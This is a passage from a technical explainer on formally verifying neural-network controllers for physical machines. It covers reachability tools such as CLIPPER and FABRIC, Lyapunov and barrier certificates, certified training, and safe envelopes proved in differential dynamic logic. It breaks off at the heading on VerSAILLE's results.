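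x/3 − 2/15 ≤ x(1) ≤ 0

The left-hand side is smallest at x = −0.2, where it equals −0.2. The computed range is therefore −0.2 to 0, which matches the true range exactly. Subtracting ranges would have given −0.6 to 0.4.

### Zonotopes and Taylor models

Verifiers that propagate sets can preserve the same links by replacing boxes with more expressive shapes. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to gₘ, called generators. It contains every point of the form

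c + s₁g₁ + … + sₘgₘ, with each factor s between −1 and 1

In the braking example, a zonotope can describe the pair (x, u) as (0.2, 0.2) + s·(0.2, 0.2). This is the diagonal of a square, whereas a box would contain the whole square. x and u share the factor s, so s cancels when the verifier subtracts one from the other, and the result is 0.

A verifier can also rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating its centre and generators. A box must keep its sides parallel to the axes, so a square that turns by 45 degrees needs a new box with twice the area. After eight such turns, the square is back where it started, but the computed box has 256 times its area. Researchers call this the wrapping effect, and it makes verifiers that use boxes less precise whenever a vehicle changes its heading.

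Nonlinear plants also bend sets, and zonotopes fit curved sets poorly because their edges are straight. A polynomial zonotope can curve because it allows powers and products of the factors. For example, the points (s, s²) form an arc that an ordinary zonotope could only enclose with a lot of empty space. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant, which keeps the two linked. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, contrasts this with immrax and CROWN-Reach, which analyse the network and the plant separately. Separate analysis lets a tool use the best available network verifier, but the tool then has to translate between two descriptions of the same set.

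*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) can avoid approximating the network by using hybrid zonotopes, in which some factors can only be −1 or 1. These factors can represent the two states of an unstable ReLU, so the computed sets are exact. However, the number of possible combinations doubles with every unstable neuron, so the method lets the user cap the number of these factors and approximate the remaining neurons. It also replaces the plant with a second trained network, so even sets that are exact for that learned model may be wrong for the machine itself.

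A Taylor model describes a quantity as a polynomial in the starting variables plus an interval that is guaranteed to contain the error. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, give an example with two starting variables, a between 0 and 0.1 and b between −0.1 and 0.5. A measurement y has the Taylor model

y = 2a² + 3b² − 0.4ab + a + [−0.01, 0.01]

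Adding the ranges of the terms puts y between −0.03 and 0.884. The verifier uses this range when a step requires numeric bounds, but it passes the polynomial to the next calculation, so later results still depend on a and b.

### Turning the network into a machine

Ivanov and colleagues developed Verisig, a verifier that rewrites the neural network as another dynamical system. This lets it reuse the kind of tool engineers used to prove the safety of physical systems long before they had neural-network controllers. Verisig works on networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which the exact ReLU encodings don't cover.

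The rewriting relies on the fact that the slope of the sigmoid at any point is σ(1 − σ). For a neuron with input x, define g(t) = σ(tx), where t is an artificial time. Then

g(0) = 0.5, g′ = x·g·(1 − g), g(1) = σ(x)

The verifier computes the neuron by starting g at 0.5 and following this equation of motion for one unit of artificial time. All the neurons in a layer evolve simultaneously. At t = 1 the system jumps to the next layer, combining the values using that layer's weights and resetting every g to 0.5, and the process repeats. A system that alternates between smooth motion and jumps is called a hybrid system. Verisig combines the network's hybrid system with the plant's, pausing physical time while the network computes. It then passes the combined system to Flow\*, an existing tool that tracks hybrid systems with Taylor models.

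This conversion is exact, but following the artificial motion of every neuron is slow. In the 2020 version, Ivanov and colleagues replace it with a direct approximation of the sigmoid. For instance, suppose the measurement y above enters a neuron that computes σ(0.2y + 0.1). The input z = 0.2y + 0.1 lies between 0.094 and 0.277. Around the middle of that range the sigmoid is close to

0.546 + 0.248(z − 0.185) − 0.011(z − 0.185)²

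Taylor's theorem guarantees that the error of the unrounded polynomial is less than 0.00002. The verifier substitutes the polynomial for z and gets a Taylor model of the neuron's output in terms of a and b. On four problems, including a quadrotor and a racing car that steers by laser range measurements, the new version was about ten times faster and no less precise.

Ivanov and colleagues also compared Verisig with NNV, a verifier that analyses the network and the plant in turn. They tuned both to take about the same time on a cruise-control problem, and Verisig's sets were much smaller. They think this is probably because Verisig treats the loop as one system, while NNV may add error each time it passes a set from one analysis to the other.

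### The whole loop as one optimisation problem

Another family of verifiers expresses the links between states as constraints and uses a solver to find the states' extreme values. OVERTVerify and its successor OvertPoly do this with the mixed-integer encoding of ReLUs described earlier. The solver also needs piecewise-linear constraints for the plant. To build them, OvertPoly places a grid over the possible states, computes upper and lower bounds on each nonlinear term at the grid points, and joins these bounds into surfaces made of flat pieces that enclose the term. Extra binary variables select the piece that applies.

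*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to use such an encoding. In concrete analysis, the solver finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable after one step, and the next step starts from the box these values form. The link between state and command is kept within a step, so the solver would find that x − u = 0 in the braking example. But each new box discards the links between the state variables and between one step and the next. Symbolic analysis preserves these links by putting several steps into one problem, but it needs a new copy of the network and the plant for every step, each with its own yes-or-no variables. In practice, verifiers combine the two and run symbolic analysis over a few steps at a time.

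Choosing between propagating sets and solving one large optimisation problem therefore mostly means trading precision against size, though the optimisation approach isn't always more precise. Ivanov and colleagues built a mixed-integer version of their verifier, in which straight pieces enclose the sigmoid. It matched the Taylor models on small networks with few inputs. With larger networks, more inputs or wider input ranges, it was much slower and less precise, because straight pieces fit the sigmoid less closely than a polynomial does.

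### Working backwards from danger

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and finds which earlier states lead to them. If no permitted starting state is among them, the machine is safe. Bak and Tran found their collisions this way. They divided all possible collisions into small sets, and for each set they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. This step is easy because an aircraft turning at a fixed rate follows linear equations, which the verifier can run in reverse.

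A network is harder to run in reverse because many inputs may produce the same output. Bak and Tran solved this by rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network uses them. Any bounded set of earlier states then contains finitely many rounded states, so the verifier can run the network forward on each and keep those that produce the required advice. This works for a network of any size or type. The verifier repeats the step until no earlier states remain, which proves that collision impossible. If it instead reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and the encounter has not yet begun, the rounded system is unsafe. Bak and Tran then made the grid finer until they found collisions that also occurred with the original networks, without any rounding.

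Disturbances complicate the backward view. Suppose slopes in the road can add anything from −0.1 to 0.1 to the excess speed at every step of the braking loop, and consider the target range −0.2 to 0.2. Two different sets lead to it:

- From any x between −0.1 and 0.6, the next state must lie in the target, whatever the slope.
- From any x between −0.3 and 0.8, the next state may lie in the target, for at least one slope.

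If the target is the goal, a proof needs the "must" set, and any approximation has to lie inside the true set. If the target is unsafe, the proof needs the "may" set, and any approximation has to contain the true set.

FABRIC computes both kinds of set for nonlinear plants. For the "may" set, it uses a mixed-integer solver to find the extreme values of each state variable one or more steps before the target. These values define a box, which is usually loose at first because the solver has to enclose the network and the plant over every state in which the machine might operate. FABRIC therefore repeats the calculation inside that box, where the enclosures are tighter, until the box stops shrinking. On a problem about controlling the orientation of a rigid body, the final box had less than 1/2,900 of the volume of the one an earlier tool computed, and it took less time to compute. For the "must"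 set, FABRIC samples points inside the "may" set, chooses a box based on the samples that reach the target, and uses forward analysis to prove that every state in the box reaches the target.

FABRIC then joins the two directions. With a horizon of 50 steps, for example, it might follow the starting set forward for 47 steps and the goal and unsafe sets backward for three. The machine reaches its goal if the forward set at step 47 lies inside the goal's "must" set. It stays safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe states through step 47 and the last one also avoids the unsafe set's "may" sets. Most of the steps are forward because each backward step takes more computation.

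Akinwande and colleagues tested FABRIC on three plants, with three sizes of network for each. On a simple model of a car, forward analysis with OvertPoly's method took 1,158 to 2,928 seconds. FABRIC needs separate runs for the "reach" and "avoid" halves, which together took 521 to 793 seconds. On an easier problem, a cart with a rotating weight, FABRIC took 17 to 26 seconds, while forward analysis took two or three. On the orientation problem, FABRIC's two runs together took up to twice as long as forward analysis. Backward analysis saved time on only one of the three plants, and users still have to choose by hand how many steps to run in each direction.

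### CLIPPER: one graph for network and plant

Open-loop verifiers gained most of their speed from bound propagation on graphics processors, which the optimisation-based tools for closed loops could not use. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, presents CLIPPER, which converts OvertPoly's enclosure of the plant into a form that bound propagation can handle.

Bound propagation needs one upper and one lower line for every operation, whereas OvertPoly's surfaces have many pieces. CLIPPER gets an upper line by choosing any slope a and then raising the line until it clears the upper limit U(p) at every grid point p:

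f(x) ≤ a·x + b, where b is the largest value of U(p) − a·p

For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, with grid points at 0, 0.5 and 1 and upper limits 0, 0.25 and 1, a slope of 1 gives an intercept b of 0. The upper line is then x, which is up to 0.25 too high. If CLIPPER cuts the range at 0.5, it can use x/2 on the left and 1.5x − 0.5 on the right. Both are at most about 0.06 too high. Any slope gives a valid bound, so CLIPPER can improve the slopes by gradient methods, as α,β-CROWN does for ReLUs.

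With such lines available, the plant becomes another set of operations in the same graph as the network. CLIPPER copies both for each time step and connects the copies in a chain. It can then propagate a bound on a late state back through every step to the starting state, which preserves the links that boxes lose. Doing this for every step would be slow, so CLIPPER first computes a box at each step and runs the longer symbolic calculation only where the box fails the check.

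If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem. It can cut the starting set, fix a neuron as on or off, or cut the range of a state variable at a later step, which has no counterpart in open-loop verification. It estimates how much each cut would improve the bound from the gradient of the bound at that point in the graph, then makes the most promising cut. On two test problems, Akinwande and colleagues allowed 96 pieces and compared cuts anywhere in the loop with cuts to the starting set alone. Cutting anywhere gave final sets that were 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller but took 15% to 25% longer.

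### What CLIPPER proved

Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 problems from the 2025 closed-loop competition. They count ten as solved by CLIPPER, but in four of those the controller violates the specification, and CLIPPER only had to compute the reachable sets. Random sampling found no violation in the other eight of the 12 problems, so they are a better test of whether a tool can prove safety. The table gives the time in seconds for each proof.

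| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 0.5 | 60.4 | 12.0 | 111 |
| Cart with rotating weight | 0.7 | 2.0 | 562 | 984 |
| Simple car model | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Orientation control | 3.5 | no proof | unsupported | unsupported |
| Robot navigation, standard network | 865 | 265 | unsupported | unsupported |
| Robot navigation, robust network | 106 | 7.4 | unsupported | unsupported |
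| Quadrotor | no proof | no proof | unsupported | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | no proof | unsupported | unsupported |

CLIPPER was faster than the mixed-integer tools on all four problems that they support, by a factor of 3.5 to about 1,400. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since CLIPPER uses a graphics processor and the others use a conventional solver. CLIPPER also accepts controllers with smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which the other tools cannot encode.

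The result is much closer against CORA. CLIPPER proved six of the eight problems, and CORA proved five of those six, missing only orientation control, which immrax and CROWN-Reach also proved. CORA was about 3 to 14 times faster on the simple car and the two navigation problems, and it computed the smallest final set on six of the 12 problems, compared with two for CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CLIPPER still reports each set as a box. In all three problems where CORA was faster, a vehicle changes its heading, and boxes fit a rotating set badly. CLIPPER makes up for this by splitting more, which takes time. CORA does worse on larger systems, and it failed to compute usable sets for the airplane, with 12 state variables, and the rigid body, with six. CLIPPER handled both.

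No tool in this comparison verified the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft. CORA did verify the quadrotor in the 2026 competition, but the competition models its motion in continuous time, while Akinwande and colleagues model it in discrete steps. CLIPPER's proofs therefore do not cover what the machine does between steps.

CLIPPER never split a neuron in any of these problems. The simple car's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first pass, and most of the error in the bounds came from enclosing the plant, so splitting states was always the better choice. CLIPPER also split only states for a larger network, used with a braking car that has a simulated camera. Akinwande and colleagues expect that the cases still unproved for that network will need neuron splits, which CLIPPER supports.

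## The case for training the controller to be provable

When a proof fails, as it did for the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft, researchers can build better tools or train networks that existing tools can verify. Many of the people who build the tools support the second approach. Tran, Xiang and Johnson, who developed the NNV verifier, wrote that safety-critical uses will need training methods with verification built in. Li and colleagues devote part of their α,β-CROWN tutorial to such methods, and the developers of immrax have put their tool's bounds into a training loss. *Trainify*, a paper on reinforcement learning, adds that finding faults only after training makes both training and deployment slower and more expensive.

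### What ordinary training leaves out

A training loss is usually an average over sampled states, whereas a proof must cover every state in a region. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites this mismatch as one reason stability guarantees are hard to obtain for neural networks. Most machine learning can tolerate a few errors on a test set, but a single violation anywhere in the region makes a proof impossible.

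Rare violations add very little to the loss. If a controller breaks its specification by 0.1 on one-millionth of the states, those states add 0.0000001 to the average loss, and a batch of 1,000 random samples has about one chance in a thousand of containing any of them. Such a region can still be wide. In a system with ten state variables, a box that spans a quarter of each variable's range fills only about a millionth of the space. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) point out in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* that thin regions are just as easy to miss.

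An ordinary loss also gives the network no reason to be easy to verify. Take the small braking controller from the earlier sections and add two neurons that cancel each other out:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x)

The output is the same for every w, so any loss that depends only on the output is also the same. But a verifier that uses bound propagation computes bounds for each neuron separately. For x between −1 and 1, its best upper bound on y is 0.75 when w is 0 and 5.5 when w is 10, although the true maximum is 0.5 in both cases.

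Splitting the inputs at x = 0 would solve the problem here, because both extra neurons switch on at that point. But a trained network may have hundreds of neurons that partly cancel and switch on at different points, so the verifier may need many splits. Ordinary training does not penalize such networks, but how often it produces them would have to be measured.

### Lyapunov certificates

The training loss can reward provability only if it includes the condition that the verifier will check. Following reachable sets through 50 control periods at every training step would take a lot of computation, so much of this research uses certificates, which require checking only one control period.

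A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, like the height of a point in a bowl with the machine's target at the bottom. For a loop x(t+1) = g(x(t)) whose target is 0, V must satisfy three conditions:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1

The height then falls by at least the fraction κ at every step, so the state approaches the target. For the loop that halves its state, V(x) = x² works with κ = 0.75, since (x/2)² is a quarter of x². In continuous time, the third condition limits the rate of change of V along the machine's motion.

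The guarantee has no time limit, even though the verifier examines only one step of the controller and plant. However, the verifier has to check a whole region of states, not just those the machine reaches from its starting set, and someone first has to find V.

The third condition often holds only near the target. For example, the loop x(t+1) = x(t)³ goes from 0.9 to 0.73 and then 0.39, but from 1.1 it goes to 1.33 and then 2.36. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target, which here is every x between −1 and 1. For most nonlinear machines this region is hard to compute exactly, so researchers prove that a simpler set lies inside it. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, look for the largest set of the form V(x) ≤ c on which V decreases everywhere except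 at the target.

Proving that V decreases throughout a box is not enough, because a state near the edge may step outside, where V may rise again. Li and colleagues therefore choose a level ρ and have the verifier prove that at least one of the following holds for every x in the box:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and g(x) is also in the box

A machine that starts in the box with V below ρ is then still there after one step, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. Researchers call this set of states forward invariant. If it contains no unsafe states, a machine that starts in it stays safe for as long as it runs.

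### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without requiring the machine to approach a target. It is a function h that is zero or positive on the safe states and negative elsewhere. In continuous time, its rate of change must satisfy

h′ ≥ −α·h wherever h ≥ 0, for some α > 0

Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. As h gets closer to zero it must fall more slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

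In the car-following problem, a natural choice for h is the gap minus the safe distance, or d − 10 − 1.4v. Assume for simplicity that the follower's acceleration a responds instantly to the command. Then h changes at the rate (lead speed − v) − 1.4a. With the lead car at 25, the follower at 30 and α = 0.5, a gap of 80 gives h = 28, and the condition allows any acceleration up to 6.4. At a gap of 52, h is 0 and the car must brake at 3.6 or harder. To prove safety, a verifier must show that the network's command satisfies the condition in every state where h is at least zero.

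### Learning a controller and its certificate together

For a linear machine, engineers can find a Lyapunov function by solving a set of equations. Nonlinear machines have no comparable general method, so researchers often represent V as a second neural network and train it together with the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use this loss at each sampled state:

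ReLU(V(g(x)) − V(x) + δ)

The loss is zero if V falls by at least δ. Since g contains the controller, training can reduce the loss by changing the controller so that the next state has a lower value of V, or by changing V itself. A verifier given a finished controller can only change V.

Training both networks from random weights often fails, partly because a random controller may make the machine unstable. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore start by training the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from a linear approximation of the machine. They then train V with the controller fixed, and finally train the two together.

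The loss still covers only samples. Counterexample-guided training deals with this by repeatedly looking for the states that the samples missed:

1. Train the controller and V on the current set of states.
2. Run a gradient search, like the one α,β-CROWN starts with, for states where V fails to decrease. Add any violations to the training set and continue training.
3. Give both networks to a verifier, and stop if it proves the conditions.
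4. Otherwise, add the verifier's counterexamples to the training set and return to step 1.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli write the final phase as a loop that runs "while not Verified", and nothing guarantees that it ends. Correcting the networks at one state can create a violation at another, and the region contains infinitely many states. The region may also include states from which no controller can bring the machine back with its motor, and then no certificate exists. Loose bounds can also stall the loop. The verifier encloses the plant between linear bounds, so it may reject a state where V actually falls by enough. The sample loss there is already zero, so adding that state to the training set changes nothing.

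Near the target, the decrease in V approaches zero, so numerical errors can hide its sign. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from their proof, so they do not prove that the state converges to the target itself. Hu and colleagues cover this neighbourhood with a separate analysis of the linearised machine. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos instead include a quadratic term in V that guarantees a decrease near the target.

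On small problems the loop usually ends quickly. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tried six designs for V on a pendulum with two state variables, running each five times with a 15-minute limit. Of the 30 runs, 29 ended in a proof, after an average of one to nine rounds depending on the design. But Li and colleagues warn that the method typically needs specially designed starting weights and that the networks it produces may still be hard to verify. Counterexamples change which states the loss covers, but the loss still doesn't measure how tight the verifier's bounds are.

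### Certified training

Certified training puts the verifier's bounds into the loss. Let m(x) be the margin by which state x satisfies the condition, so that a negative value means a violation. The usual loss and the certified loss then look almost the same:

sample loss = average over states xᵢ of ReLU(−m(xᵢ))

certified loss = average over boxes Bᵢ of ReLU(−L(Bᵢ))

Here L(B) is the verifier's lower bound on m over the box B, and the boxes together cover the region. A certified loss of zero therefore proves that the condition holds at every state in the region.

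Training also needs to know how L changes when a weight changes. For a box with lower limits l and upper limits u, bound propagation produces a linear function A·x + b that never exceeds m. The smallest value of this function on the box is

L = A⁺·l + A⁻·u + b

where A⁺ keeps the positive coefficients of A and A⁻ keeps the negative ones. The verifier gets A and b by multiplying and adding the network's weights and the slopes of the lines around each neuron. Standard machine-learning software can differentiate all these operations, so it can compute the gradient of L with respect to every weight, just as it does for an ordinary loss.

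The braking controller with the two cancelling neurons shows the effect. The requirement is that y never exceeds 0.5. The sample loss and its gradient are zero for every w, so training on it leaves a weight of 10 unchanged. With a single box from −1 to 1, the verifier's upper bound on y is 0.5 + 0.5w for any w of at least 1. The certified loss is therefore 0.5w, and training on it makes w smaller. At w = 0, the bound is still 0.75 and the loss is 0.25. Splitting the box at x = 0 then reduces the loss to zero.

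*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) applies this combination of training and splitting to controllers. Li and colleagues keep a list of boxes that together cover the region. When training cannot push the bound for a box above zero, they split the box and add the pieces to the list. The loss can also include counterexamples, which are easier to find inside small boxes. For a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, the model from certified training took a fifth as long to verify as one from counterexample-guided training.

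The main difficulty is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does when a verifier divides a starting set. Training for tighter bounds may also reduce the controller's performance.

### Training on sets of inputs

Training on regions predates its use with Lyapunov functions. In *Art*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) objected that researchers verified networks only after training them, and proposed a training method that would make the network correct by construction. The method divides the inputs into regions and computes how far the network's outputs could violate the specification in each. Training reduces these worst-case violations along with the ordinary error, and the method subdivides regions where the bounds remain too loose. If the worst-case violation reaches zero, the network needs no separate proof. However, the specifications cover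 only the network's outputs, so the method doesn't prove anything about a plant's behavior.

*Trainify* applies a similar refinement loop to reinforcement learning. Training starts with a coarse division of the state space that a verifier can check quickly. If verification fails, the method uses the counterexamples to refine the division and continues training.

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims to train controllers that still work when their inputs are slightly wrong, for instance from sensor noise. Ordinary reinforcement learning feeds the network one input at a time and adjusts the weights using one gradient. The set-based method feeds the network the whole set of inputs that the noise could produce and trains with a set of gradients. Controllers trained this way could be proved robust to large disturbances. Adversarial training, which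 searches the set for a single bad input, improved controllers only against the search used in training.

That finding also raises a doubt about counterexample-guided training, which depends on a similar search. But the verifier in the training loop can supply counterexamples that the search missed, and a controller passes only if the verifier proves the conditions.

### Conditions that hold by design

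Researchers can also choose a formula for V that satisfies some of the conditions whatever the network's weights are. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare several such formulas. One of the simplest is

V(x) = ReLU(n(x) − n(0)) + ε·|x|

where n is any network, ε is a small positive number and |x| is the sum of the absolute values of the state variables. At the target both terms are zero. Everywhere else the ReLU is at least zero and the last term is positive. The first two Lyapunov conditions therefore always hold, and the verifier only has to prove that V decreases.

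Another of their designs, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, uses

V(x) = ½·‖G(x) − G(0)‖²

where the bars denote ordinary distance. The structure of G ensures that moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at least μr and at most νr. It follows that V(x) always lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖².

The upper limit affects how much of the state space the proof covers. The certified region is roughly the largest set V(x) < c that fits inside the verified box. If that set is long and thin, its ends reach the edge of the box while most of the box remains uncovered. Keeping ν close to μ makes the set rounder. In single pendulum runs with μ fixed at 0.5, the certified area was 1,511 with ν = 1 and 232 with ν = 16. Ledesma Martin and Pauli caution that overly strict limits may leave the network unable to represent any valid V.

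The same approach works for the controller. Hu and colleagues build theirs so that its command is exactly zero at the target. They also pass its output through a tanh function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and scale the result to the actuator's range. The network then cannot command more than the actuator can deliver, so the verifier does not have to check this.

### What the 2026 papers certified

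Three papers from 2026 show what these methods can currently do. Two are the papers by Junnarkar and colleagues and by Ledesma Martin and Pauli. The third, *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026), puts a verifier's bounds directly into the loss. The times in the table cover both training and proof. The areas for Ledesma Martin and Pauli are averages over five runs with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz design.

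| Paper | System | State variables | Certified region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor | 10 | Positions ±10 m, speeds ±5 m/s, roll and pitch ±22.5° | 11 min |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | Pendulum with disturbed torque | 4, two of them inside the controller | Area 12.5 (angle × angular speed) | 32 min |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum | 2 | Area 821 (angle × angular speed) | 4 min |
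| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Vehicle following a circle | 2 | Area 24 (distance × heading error) | 3 min |

The two pendulum areas are not comparable, although both pendulums have the same mass and length. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's motor can apply about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Junnarkar and colleagues' motor can apply barely enough, and their proof must also hold when a disturbance changes the torque by up to a tenth of the motor's limit.

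Ledesma Martin and Pauli got much of their certified area without further training. Once the verifier had proved the conditions on the training region, they had it check successive rings around that region until a proof failed. On the pendulum, this raised the average certified area from 132 to 821. A neural V helped on the pendulum, where the Polyak-Łojasiewicz design certified 2.5 times the area of a plain quadratic function, but not on the vehicle, where the quadratic function certified 2.3 times the area of the neural design.

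#### Robust performance through adversarial training

Junnarkar and colleagues prove a limit on how strongly disturbances affect the pendulum. Their V may rise, but only by an amount that the disturbance accounts for:

V(next state) − V(x) ≤ γ²d² − e²

Here d is the size of the disturbance, e is the pendulum's deviation from its target, and γ sets how much deviation the specification allows. Summing this inequality over a run bounds the total squared deviation in terms of the total squared disturbance and the starting value of V. The verifier must also prove that the state never leaves the certified region.

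Training combines random samples, the worst points a gradient search can find, and a term that rewards a larger region. Verifying the result with α,β-CROWN took 26 of the 32 minutes.

The final region was 78 times larger than the one certified by an older method, which replaces each nonlinear function with a quadratic constraint. Most of that gain came from the verifier, α,β-CROWN, which certified an area 51 times larger than the older method did for the same initial controller and V, before any training. Training V alone raised the area from 8.2 to 10.8, and training V and the controller together raised it to 12.5. In a second experiment, where the motor's response could be off by up to 25%, the older method certified an area of 0.8, α,β-CROWN certified 6.0 before training, and joint training raised this to 8.1. The results for this pendulum are therefore at least as strong a case for better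 verifiers as for better training.

They also show that adversarial training can produce a provable controller, at least on a small system. After joint training in the first experiment, the gradient search found no violations within an area of 13.1, and α,β-CROWN proved that there were none in 12.5 of it.

#### Contraction for a ten-state quadrotor

A Lyapunov function usually proves convergence to one fixed target, but a drone has to follow many different paths. Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore use contraction, which means any two trajectories move closer together at an exponential rate. They train one network as the controller and another to define the distance between two states.

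For the quadrotor, contraction depends on a 10 × 10 matrix that changes with the state. Bound propagation gives a range for each of its 100 entries. The extreme values of these ranges can be combined into about 10^30 matrices, but a theorem about matrices of this kind reduces the number that must be checked to 1,024. A graphics processor can check these in parallel during training. A loss of zero proves that the whole region is contracting, so no separate verification is needed after training.

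How the matrix is written also matters. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with two formulas that are always equal. For the same input ranges, bound propagation gives −5.75 to 1.5 for one and −5 to 0 for the other. A proof requires that the value is never positive, so only the second formula works. Harapanahalli and colleagues also kept the number of boxes small by splitting only the roll and pitch angles, and enlarged the region in steps from 1% of its final size.

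This is the largest system of the three, but the result does not yet prove safety because it does not show that the drone stays inside the certified region. In simulation, some trajectories left the region before returning. The result also assumes no limit on the control commands.

The path-following guarantee requires a tube around the path to fit inside the region. The simplest check covers only starts very close to the path. Roll and pitch must stay within 0.39 radians of level, so the tube's radius cannot exceed 0.39, and the paper's limits on the learned distance reduce the permitted starting error to about a seventh of that. To pass this check, the drone must start within about 0.06 of the planned state, measured across metres, metres per second and radians combined. A less cautious calculation could permit a larger error, but it would require finding shortest paths under the learned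 distance, which is difficult. The simulated drones started from random states throughout the region and still converged to their paths. Harapanahalli and colleagues list keeping the drone inside the region and limiting its commands as future work.

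## The case for proving a safe envelope around the network

The certificates in the previous section each apply to one trained controller, so retraining it means proving everything again. Other researchers use control theory to prove which commands are safe for the machine in each state. These commands form a safe envelope. The proof does not refer to any network, so they need to do it only once. Engineers can then prove that a particular network always stays inside the envelope, or add software that keeps it there. Within the envelope, the network can optimise comfort, speed or energy use.

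### A braking envelope

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a line it must not cross, p metres ahead. If it brakes with deceleration b, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. It can therefore stop in time whenever

p ≥ v²/(2b)

This condition describes the safe states but not the safe commands. The car holds each command for a control period T, so the envelope permits an acceleration a only if a safe stop is still possible when the period ends:

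p − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/(2b)

The left side is the distance that remains after the period, and the right side is the stopping distance at the new speed. The envelope always permits full braking. The table shows what each command requires for a car that is moving at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², with a period of half a second.

| Command | Distance covered in the period | Stopping distance afterwards | Total needed |
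|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 m | 44.1 m | 54.35 m |
| Hold speed | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.375 m | 30.625 m | 40 m |

At 60 metres from the line, the network may choose any of the three actions. At 52 metres it may hold its speed or brake, and at 45 metres it must brake.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the car can stop in time now. If the network's acceleration passes the test, the car can also stop in time at the next update, because the test requires it. If the car brakes fully instead, it can still stop in time because the remaining distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. The condition therefore holds at every later update, so it is an invariant, like the forward-invariant sets in the previous section, and the guarantee has no time limit.

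### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, expresses arguments like this in a form that a computer can check. It describes a machine as a short program. The instructions include "choose any value", "continue only if this condition holds", "follow these equations of motion for a while" and "repeat any number of times". The braking car becomes:

repeat: choose any a; continue only if the envelope permits a; drive for at most T seconds

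A dL formula can then state that the car has not crossed the line after any run of this program. "Choose any a" covers every controller that respects the envelope, and "repeat" covers trips of any length. Since b and T can remain symbols, one proof covers every braking strength and every control period. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks each step of the proof. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on certified drug dosing, points out that dL can prove such invariants even when the equations of motion have no closed-form solution.

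### VerSAILLE: from the envelope to the network

A proof about the envelope says nothing yet about a particular network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, make the connection with a method called VerSAILLE. It has four steps:

1. Prove in dL that the envelope is safe, using an invariant.
2. Translate the envelope into a monitor, a formula that is true only if the envelope permits the new command in the current state. An existing technique called ModelPlex does this automatically and proves the translation correct. For the braking car, the monitor is the inequality that the commanded acceleration must satisfy.
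3. Ask a network verifier whether any input satisfies the invariant but leads to a command that violates the monitor.
4. If no such input exists, conclude that the machine is safe with this network in control, for as long as it runs.

The third step is open-loop. The verifier needs no equations of motion and no copies of the network for later time steps, because the dL proof already covers the motion. The fourth step follows by the same induction as before, because the network gives a permitted command in every state that satisfies the invariant. To make this rigorous, Teuber and colleagues construct a dL program that behaves exactly like the network and show that the envelope permits everything the program does. After retraining the network, engineers only have to repeat the third step.

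That step is harder than the usual open-loop question because the stopping distance contains v², and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a tool, N3V, that encloses the nonlinear conditions between linear pieces and divides the inputs into regions that an ordinary verifier can handle. Some of the resulting counterexamples violate only the linear approximation, so N3V checks each counterexample against the exact condition. This is feasible because a ReLU network is linear wherever its activation pattern stays the same. The method is therefore sound and complete for ReLU networks.

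### What VerSAILLE found

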